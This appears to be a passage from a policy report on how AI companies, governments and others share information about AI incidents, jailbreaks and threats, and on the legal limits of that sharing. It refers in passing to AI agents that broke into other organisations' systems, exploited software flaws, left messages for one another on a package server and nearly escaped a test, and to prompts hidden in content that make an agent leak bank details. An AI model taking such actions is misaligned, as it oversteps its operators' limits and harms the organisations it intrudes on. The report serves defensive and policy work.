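OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which its members exchange confidential information about their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists what they may share:

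- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts or methods that get a model past its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share the attacker's identity and methods as well as technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, hacking skill or a model's ability to act autonomously.

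The Forum reports that members have exchanged all of these, including collections of jailbreaks, and have improved their safeguards as a result. It has also used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for questions whose answers have both peaceful and dangerous uses. But it gives no numbers or deadline for sharing, and outsiders can't check its account because the exchange is confidential.

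The best-documented use of the channel is sharing signs of "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on another company's outputs without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share these signs through the Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Each company gains by sharing because all three lose customers to the same outsiders, but a company has no similar incentive to report its own escaped agent.

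The agreement could cover escaped agents under "capabilities of concern", but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it that way. Anthropic began searching its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face, which suggests that the announcement mattered more than any private warning. The early signs at OpenAI had apparently not reached the company's incident leaders, so those leaders could not have shared them with other companies under any agreement.

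In November 2026 the Forum also proposed a system for grading jailbreaks, modelled on the scores that security staff use for software flaws. The system rates each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). A common scale would help recipients decide which warnings to read first.

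The main limit is that the Forum shares information only among its members. It wants to try sharing with non-members, but plans to start with other frontier AI companies. A company that only uses an agent to process invoices cannot take part.

### Reporting to the US government

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) brings companies and government agencies together to plan for attacks and respond to them. In January 2025 it published a playbook based on its two AI exercises, with contributions from about 150 specialists. The playbook tells AI providers, developers and adopters how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, and explains what CISA may do with that information. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI incidents companies have reported through JCDC.

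CISA has since lost staff and influence. An industry source told Axios that cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). That is a single anonymous source, but the White House has also given CISA no visible part in its new AI task force. President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later, experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

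CISA helps run **Gold Eagle**, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July 2026 for software flaws that AI models discover. Several companies may use AI to scan the same program and report the same flaw to its volunteer maintainers many times. Gold Eagle is meant to check the reports, remove duplicates and help fix the most urgent flaws first. It then notifies the software's makers through VINCE, a platform CISA already uses for disclosing flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies taking part.

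Gold Eagle could have handled the flaw in Artifactory, but not the agents' tendency to look for such flaws. Agent behaviour belongs in the **voluntary reports to NIST and NSA** that the Key Practices recommend. This channel is only seven weeks old and has had little time to produce anything. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator as an important design choice. NIST has an advantage here because, like NASA in aviation, it doesn't license or punish the companies that report to it. Foreign companies may be reluctant to report to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

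Other developers benefit from these reports only if the agencies pass on the lessons. Before reporting, a company should ask who will see the report, whether the agency will remove the company's name, and whether the company will get anything in return.

The arrangement may soon change. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, its vice chair described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Much of this sharing relies on a 2015 law that is due to expire in December.

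### MITRE's database and the laboratories' own reports

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in October 2024, is the most open channel. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised data on other incidents. MITRE (2024) doesn't promise membership, but the prospect of it gives companies a reason to contribute, which the government's indicator programme did not.

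More than 15 organisations worked on the wider project, including banks, a hospital group, security companies, Microsoft and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing centre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not listed among them. The database may therefore suit companies that deploy AI better than those that develop it, but outsiders can't judge how much members learn from it because there are no public figures on the reports it has received.

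Public threat reports require no membership. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on people who misuse AI, usually after closing their accounts. The companies can see activity that a victim can't, such as what the attacker asked the model to do. Google's work on ARTEX, for example, gave defenders a measure of the time they have between the first compromised account and deep access.

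These reports tend to arrive late. Google and Microsoft described the ARTEX attacks months after they began. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account in mid-November. That account explained how the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks, but security researchers complained that it contained no indicators they could search for in their own logs.

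Each laboratory also chooses what to publish, and has less reason to report on its own agent, which makes it look careless, than on a foreign spy, which makes it look vigilant. The developers did publish their own failures in 2026, but often weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, as CNA points out. Attackers can also read public reports. These reports are therefore good for learning about methods and planning defences, but a company under attack shouldn't wait for one.

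### SAFE, an exchange that is still a draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only proposal designed mainly around what agents do by themselves. The Open Secure AI Alliance published it for comment on 4 August 2026, and Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it. Nvidia announced the alliance in July, days after the Hugging Face incident became public, and the Linux Foundation now runs it.

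Developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and infrastructure operators could all take part. Government agencies could watch but would have no control. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

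Members would also report certain near-misses and preserve the prompts, tool calls and permissions involved, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An Nvidia executive compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder, saying it captures everything the agent does. This slightly overstates what a harness captures, since it can miss what a script does after the agent starts it.

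An agent's intent makes no difference under the draft. A company would have to report a break-in even if its agent believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's models did. On its face, the rule also covers hijacked agents, which the American definition of a control incident leaves out. But the invoice agent that pays the wrong supplier might not qualify, because it doesn't enter anyone else's system. OpenAI's message board of 27 June would probably have counted as a near-miss at most.

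| Who hears | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|
| Affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Customers, after a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in confidence | Four business days |
| The public, in a preliminary report | 30 days, where appropriate |
| Update on repairs | 90 days |

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented it, SAFE would have received a report by 18 August, 23 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The 72-hour limit wouldn't have helped the agency, which wasn't an OpenAI customer in this case, and OpenAI could have argued that notifying it after 29 days of checking was as soon as possible. As Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe the draft, it sets a firm deadline for reporting to the exchange but only a vague one for notifying outside victims. The alliance should fix this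 before it starts taking reports.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation suggests SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and policies that software can read. All of this is still a plan, and in September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presented SAFE as a request for comments.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were also missing from the alliance's membership list in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). These companies have the most to report, because they are the ones whose models broke into real organisations during tests. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them.

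SAFE offers no formal safe harbour, which would protect companies that disclose damaging facts about themselves. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies want to share. That is plausible for companies that have nothing damaging to disclose yet, but their willingness will be tested when a member's own agent breaks into a customer's systems.

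### Where the AI-ISAC stands

The US government's planned AI-ISAC does not appear to exist yet. The White House's AI Action Plan called for it in July 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, working with the government's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director. The last detailed official update came on 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen of CISA spoke at an industry event. He told reporters that agencies were still circulating a draft memo on how to set up the AI-ISAC and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The AI-ISAC had not launched by the autumn.

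An AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert banks, hospitals and power companies.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, thinks a separate ISAC for AI is unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody sets up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is useful because it looks at all its members' threats together. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats and exchanges intelligence with other ISACs through a national council. The government can already send these groups any intelligence it has about AI attacks.

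IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members. Its argument is still convincing when applied to attackers who use AI. ARTEX used familiar methods against ordinary systems, so a hospital warned about it doesn't need a new organisation to tell it to replace exposed keys. A bank might also have to report the same attack to both FS-ISAC and the new centre.

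But the argument only covers AI as an attacker's tool, not problems such as a developer's training rewarding workarounds or an operator's agents leaving messages for one another in a package server. Another developer could use reports of such problems to check its own training runs the same day, but a hospital's security team couldn't do much with them. Sharing them calls for a group in which the main developers take part and the staff understand how models are trained. IT-ISAC or the Frontier Model Forum could host such a group, so this doesn't prove that the country needs a new centre.

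Andersen gave a different reason for taking time over the AI-ISAC, saying the government wanted to get it right so that the industry wouldn't feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group". The industry proposed SAFE six months after that statement.

Others want something larger:

- Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would work on threats together.
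- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that the designation can bring free incident response and real-time threat intelligence. A former homeland security official told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war.

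AI developers may become part of the existing system without a new sector for AI. A former CISA official told CyberScoop that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated as critical infrastructure. In July, the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, a framework for cooperation with infrastructure companies, to replace the one the administration scrapped in 2025. The former official considered it an open question whether the replacement would work better.

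The reasonable course is for companies to send warnings about attackers through the existing ISACs now and to create a smaller group for sharing information about developers' own failures. Companies have already waited more than a year for the AI-ISAC, and nothing in its published purpose requires them to wait.

### Smaller firms, open models and other countries

Smaller companies can submit incidents to MITRE, join an ISAC for their industry or apply to the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance's members include European companies such as Hugging Face and Mistral, which releases open-weight models. The US cyber director said that developers of open models also take part in Gold Eagle, but he didn't name them (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*).

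Open-weight developers can't close an attacker's account or see what most users do with a model, so they rely more than other developers on outside reports and can offer less intelligence in return. A channel that admits only companies able to contribute equally would exclude them.

Chinese developers are the largest gap in these groups' membership. DeepSeek's models were the most common choice in the ARTEX attacks, so DeepSeek is the company defenders would most like to warn. American laboratories use the Frontier Model Forum partly to catch Chinese companies copying their models, so Chinese developers are unlikely to be invited. Weatherford also told Tech.eu that the alliance vets organisations because members may not want some of them to join. Defenders can still report a flaw directly to a Chinese developer without either side joining a group.

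Outside the United States, companies mostly rely on general cybersecurity channels. The EU's NIS2 directive lets organisations set up groups to exchange threat intelligence, including near-misses, and national authorities must accept voluntary reports even from companies the law doesn't otherwise cover. In the UK, victims can go to the National Cyber Security Centre, while the AI Security Institute tests models and publishes some of its findings. Japan has an information-sharing partnership for major industries called J-CSIP, and South Korea's internet security agency runs a broader system called C-TAS. All of these can carry a warning about ARTEX, but because none was designed for an agent that breaks its operator's limits with no attacker involved, the sender may have to explain the problem from the beginning.

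### Choosing a channel

The table compares the main channels as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Channel and who runs it | Who can take part | What it carries | Speed | Who sees it | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Model weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | No published deadline | Members | Guidance, test data, work against copying |
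| JCDC (CISA) | Partner companies and agencies | Incidents and flaws in AI systems | Voluntary | CISA and those it informs | Two exercises, a playbook |
| Gold Eagle (Treasury, CISA, Pentagon) | AI developers, security firms, infrastructure operators | Software flaws that AI finds | Aims to speed up patches | Participants, software makers | No public figures |
| NIST and NSA reports | Operators of agents | Control incidents, near-misses | Voluntary | The agencies and those they inform | Too new to tell |
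| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit | Attacks and accidents involving AI | No published deadline | A trusted group, without names | No public figures |
| Laboratories' threat reports | Anyone can read | Misuse and some of the laboratory's own failures | Often weeks or months | Everyone, including attackers | Detailed accounts of attacks |
| SAFE (draft; the alliance proposes independent governance) | Alliance members | Agents' break-ins, some near-misses | Four business days | SAFE; sometimes the public later | A draft |

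None of these channels is fast enough to use first during an active attack, which may succeed within hours. If somebody is using a stolen key to control a company's invoice agent, the company should phone the model provider, the cloud host and its bank, then tell its national cyber centre. Next, it should send its ISAC the attacker's addresses and a two-line description of the method. It has to join the ISAC beforehand, because approving a new member may take longer than the attack itself.

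For **a weakness in a model**, the finder should start with the developer's private security contact. But MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that developers keep several inboxes for different kinds of report, and that telling one developer doesn't inform the others. Somebody who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models has to file four reports, and many people post it on social media instead. The group built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI in response. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already recommended a central body to sort such reports and send them to everyone affected. Until one exists, a Forum member can warn the other members through the agreement, and everybody else should list in the report which models they tested.

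Ordinary software flaws should go to the software's maker, even when an AI agent found them. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as VINCE for help.

**A near-miss** has no well-proven reporting channel. The invoice company could send an account of its blocked payment to the harness maker and the model provider, since either might change its product, and submit the same record to MITRE. A US developer whose agent nearly escaped from a test should also report to NIST and NSA. SAFE might eventually be the best place for both kinds of report, but a company shouldn't wait for the exchange to open before sharing a useful warning. It can send the test it wrote to two or three companies that use the same harness, which takes an afternoon.

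When an organisation finds **another company's agent in its systems**, the operator, if known, and the national cyber centre are still the first contacts. An ISAC can help establish whether other members have seen the same addresses, which the operator and the centre may not know. Victims who compare their logs may identify an operator that none could identify alone.

The operator of that agent can also choose its channel, and it may choose the wrong one if it reports an intrusion the way it would report a software flaw. OpenAI's outbound coordinated disclosure policy is to follow the recipient's own procedure for reporting flaws, usually through a security email address or a private report. That is sensible when an engineer has found a bug in somebody's software, but it is probably also why OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach went to an inbox for flaw reports. The policy lets OpenAI use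 another route at its discretion, and OpenAI should do so after an intrusion.

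## The law on sharing information between competitors

A company that warns a competitor about an attack may expose customers' data, break a contract or reveal something commercially useful. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the legal risk of sharing, but only for certain kinds of information. As of 5 December 2026, the act is in force but will expire after 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

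### What the act covers

The act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or weakness. The information can describe a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, a method of tricking a legitimate user, suspicious probing, an attacker's means of controlling a machine, or the harm an incident caused.

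A defensive measure is anything applied to a computer system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or flaw, such as a rule that makes payment software compare suppliers. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems or enter them without consent. The act therefore protects a company that shares a rule for blocking an attacker's server, but not one that shares a program for wiping the server.

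Both definitions depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", which means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The effort doesn't have to succeed. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service doesn't count.

The sender must also be trying to protect a system or its information, and must first remove anything that it knows identifies a particular person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can review each indicator or use software to do this. The invoice company would remove its clerk's name from a warning but could leave in the address the attacker wrote from. It might also be able to name the hijacked supplier, since DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024)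 accepts that a victim's identity is sometimes an indicator. Sharing that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but it loses the act's protection.

### The protections and where they stop

The U.S. Code sets out the main protections in *Protection from liability* and *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, and many of the limits in *Construction and preemption*. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) summarises the protections that apply to information sent to the government.

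| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company over the sharing itself | A victim can still sue over the break-in that the warning describes |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another deal with a threat | No protection for price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans |
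| Public records | Government bodies don't have to release the information under freedom of information laws | Disclosure may still be necessary in a criminal prosecution |
| Regulation | Governments can't use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | An unlawful intrusion isn't a lawful activity |
| Legal privilege | Sending information to the government doesn't waive privilege | A competitor isn't the government |

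The first and fourth limits matter most for an AI company whose own agent broke into somebody's system. The act would protect the company from being sued for telling other developers about the intrusion, but not from the victim's claim or from action by a regulator that considers the intrusion illegal.

A company that sends an indicator to the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the process that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs. DHS and the Department of Justice note that a company may be permitted to share even where it has no protection from liability. A developer that emails a voluntary report directly to NIST or the NSA should therefore ask a lawyer whether to send the technical indicators through DHS as well.

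Contracts also survive. If a developer has promised a customer to keep its logs confidential, the act doesn't release it from that promise.

Sharing under the act is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no new duty to act on it. The act also gives federal agencies no power to require a company to contribute indicators in return for receiving them, which makes free-riding hard to prevent in a government programme.

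### Two lapses and four deadlines

Congress set the act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. The dates below come from Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

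| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law signed on 2 September |

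Congress will probably have to attach another extension to a funding bill. On 30 November it had no agreed plan for a funding bill, mainly because of a dispute over paying for the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House has suggested a funding measure lasting until 31 March.

A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has put a renewal to 2035 into its version of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* notes that this version would also add a definition of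 AI. The definition alone wouldn't make every AI safety finding a cyber threat indicator.

If the law lapses, sharing does not become illegal, and information already shared keeps its protection. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Industry associations are more worried. While lobbying for an extension in July, they warned that a lapse would put the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws fundamentally at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress backdated the February renewal, but companies can't count on it to do so again.

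### Four test cases

A malicious network address is clearly covered. DHS and DOJ give the example of a newspaper that shares the addresses flooding its website with traffic.

**A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards** is covered in some cases and doubtful in others, because the act defines a security control by what the control protects. Hidden text that makes the invoice agent reveal bank details defeats a control on confidential information, so it should qualify. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon is less clearly covered, because the safeguard it defeats protects people, and the computer system keeps working and loses no private data. A lawyer could argue that the prompt interferes with the system's integrity, but no court seems to have settled the point.

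CISA's advice doesn't settle whether adversarial prompts qualify for the act's protection. In its checklist for reporting AI incidents, CISA requests the adversarial prompt and the model's response, which suggests it expects at least some prompts to qualify. But it excludes risks to human life and health from the playbook's scope, and notes that the act protects AI information only if that information meets the ordinary definitions.

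The technical facts of **an agent's uninstructed intrusion** probably qualify. The definition of a threat requires an unauthorised effort but doesn't mention a human attacker or a motive. "Malicious" command and control is likewise defined only as a method of unauthorised access or use. OpenAI could therefore have shared the flaws its agents exploited, the addresses they used and the commands they ran.

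It is less clear that the act covers sharing the reasons for the intrusion. The fact that training had rewarded workarounds might be context "necessary to describe" the agents' methods, or it might just be information about how OpenAI trains models. DHS and DOJ allow necessary context, but their example describes a system's normal operation before an attack. An agent that breaks its operator's spending rules without affecting anyone's security may not be a cybersecurity threat, so the act fits the Hugging Face attack better than the invoice agent's mistaken payment.

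**A dangerous capability** is the least likely to qualify. Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can give expert help with a pathogen. No one has acted on a computer system, and a warning would protect people from disease rather than a system from attack. A finding about hacking ability comes closer because any specific software flaws the model discovered would qualify, though its overall score on a hacking test probably wouldn't. Members of the Frontier Model Forum nevertheless share "capabilities of concern", so they presumably rely on ordinary antitrust law and their own agreement for much of that exchange.

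Daniel thinks that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add terms such as "distillation attack" (copying a model through its outputs). The act covers distillation by someone who breaks in with stolen keys but not by a customer who merely violates a consumer chatbot's terms of service, and many cases fall between these two.

### When a warning becomes coordination

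Without the act, companies can still exchange most technical warnings. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a warning about a flaw usually doesn't restrain competition, because it doesn't reveal what the sender will charge or sell, and each recipient decides for itself what to do. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took this view in a 2014 joint policy statement on cybersecurity.

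The legal risk rises when companies agree on what they will all do next, or share commercial details not needed for defence. These examples are invented.

| Usually a lawful warning | Closer to coordination |
|---|---|
| "This prompt gets past our filter." | "We'll all delay our releases until everyone has fixed it." |
| "This account attacked us from these addresses." | "None of us will serve this customer." |
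| "Our evaluator left the test machines online. Check yours." | "We'll all stop using that evaluator." |
| "Our agents exploited this flaw in a package server." | "Our next model does this better and launches in March." |

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may break antitrust law even if they have a good safety reason for it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for instance by agreeing on a specific test instead of a general delay, but they would still face a legal risk.

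On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the competitors' leaders made an illegal agreement with one another by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit concerns the pace of development, so it doesn't directly threaten the exchange of attackers' addresses. Similar public statements are also weak evidence of an agreement. But if the case reaches the stage where the plaintiffs can demand documents, they may ask for records of private safety meetings, and that prospect could make companies more cautious about holding such meetings.

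Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI took the view that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable if they concern different kinds of work. Companies can already tell one another about a jailbreak or a stolen key, as Altman's view implies. An agreement to hold back a model until it passes a shared test carries much more antitrust risk, so Amodei has the better case for seeking a waiver first.

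Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their opposition is perhaps surprising, since the Chamber is a business lobby. Guidance would reassure companies about what the government intends to prosecute. But it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, so it would help less with agreements on pace than with technical exchanges that are probably lawful anyway.

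### Meetings with the government

The 2015 act protects the sharing of indicators and defensive measures, but companies and officials also need to discuss plans, weaknesses and who would do what in an emergency. For years they did much of this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was exempt from a federal law that generally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings and publish their records. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025.

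ANCHOR-CI replaced the old council about 16 months later. AI developers have no sector of their own, so they may join such discussions mainly as suppliers to banks, hospitals or power companies. Before a developer describes a weakness at a meeting, it should ask whether the meeting is closed, who keeps the notes and whether the public could request them. It shouldn't assume that the old council's rules carried over, or that an official's presence makes an agreement between competitors lawful.

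### European limits on personal data

American protections don't override European law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a network address can be personal data if the company holding it has a lawful way to find out who used it. The EU's highest court decided this in 2016. Email addresses, account names and many prompts are personal data too.

An American sender must remove personal data that it knows to be unrelated to the threat, while a European sender needs a legal basis for sharing any personal data, including the attacker's. That basis is usually a "legitimate interest", and the GDPR's introductory text recognises network security as one, as long as the sharing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The sender must weigh that interest against the rights of the people affected, who may include the owner of a hijacked account.

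Three other rules cause trouble for AI companies in practice:

- **Suspected criminals.** The GDPR restricts private handling of data about criminal offences, so a shared blacklist of named attackers is riskier than a list of addresses.
- **Transfers abroad.** Sending personal data to an American sharing group needs an approved legal route, such as standard contract terms.
- **Disguised names.** Replacing names with codes helps, but the data remains personal for anyone who can reasonably trace the codes back to people. A 2025 ruling by the same court leaves room to treat it as anonymous for a recipient who can't.

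European competition law applies separately, and the exemption in the American act does not protect companies from it. If the invoice company is in Europe, it can still send other companies a description of the attack and a harmless test, because neither has to include personal data.

### Safeguards companies can use

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, without describing them in detail. Most of the useful precautions are simple:

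- **Fix the scope in writing.** The agreement should list what members may exchange and rule out prices, customers, release dates and product plans.
- **Choose who attends.** Security engineers need to be there, and sales staff don't. A lawyer should approve the agenda and stop a discussion that leaves it.
- **Use a form with fixed fields.** DHS and DOJ recommend standard formats because they limit what a sender can include by accident. Free text and attachments still need a person to read them.
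- **Decide separately.** Each company should choose its own response and keep a short record of why, so that it can later show there was no agreement.
- **Split mixed reports.** OpenAI could have put its agents' addresses and exploits in one document and its findings about training in another. The first has a good claim to the act's protection, while the second needs a confidentiality agreement and its own antitrust review.

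The record of each exchange should also include the date and the route. A warning sent on 11 December 2026 would keep the act's protection after a lapse, but one sent the next day might be protected only if Congress backdated another renewal. Companies should decide before then which warnings they would send without that protection, since they may need to warn others about an attack before Congress votes.
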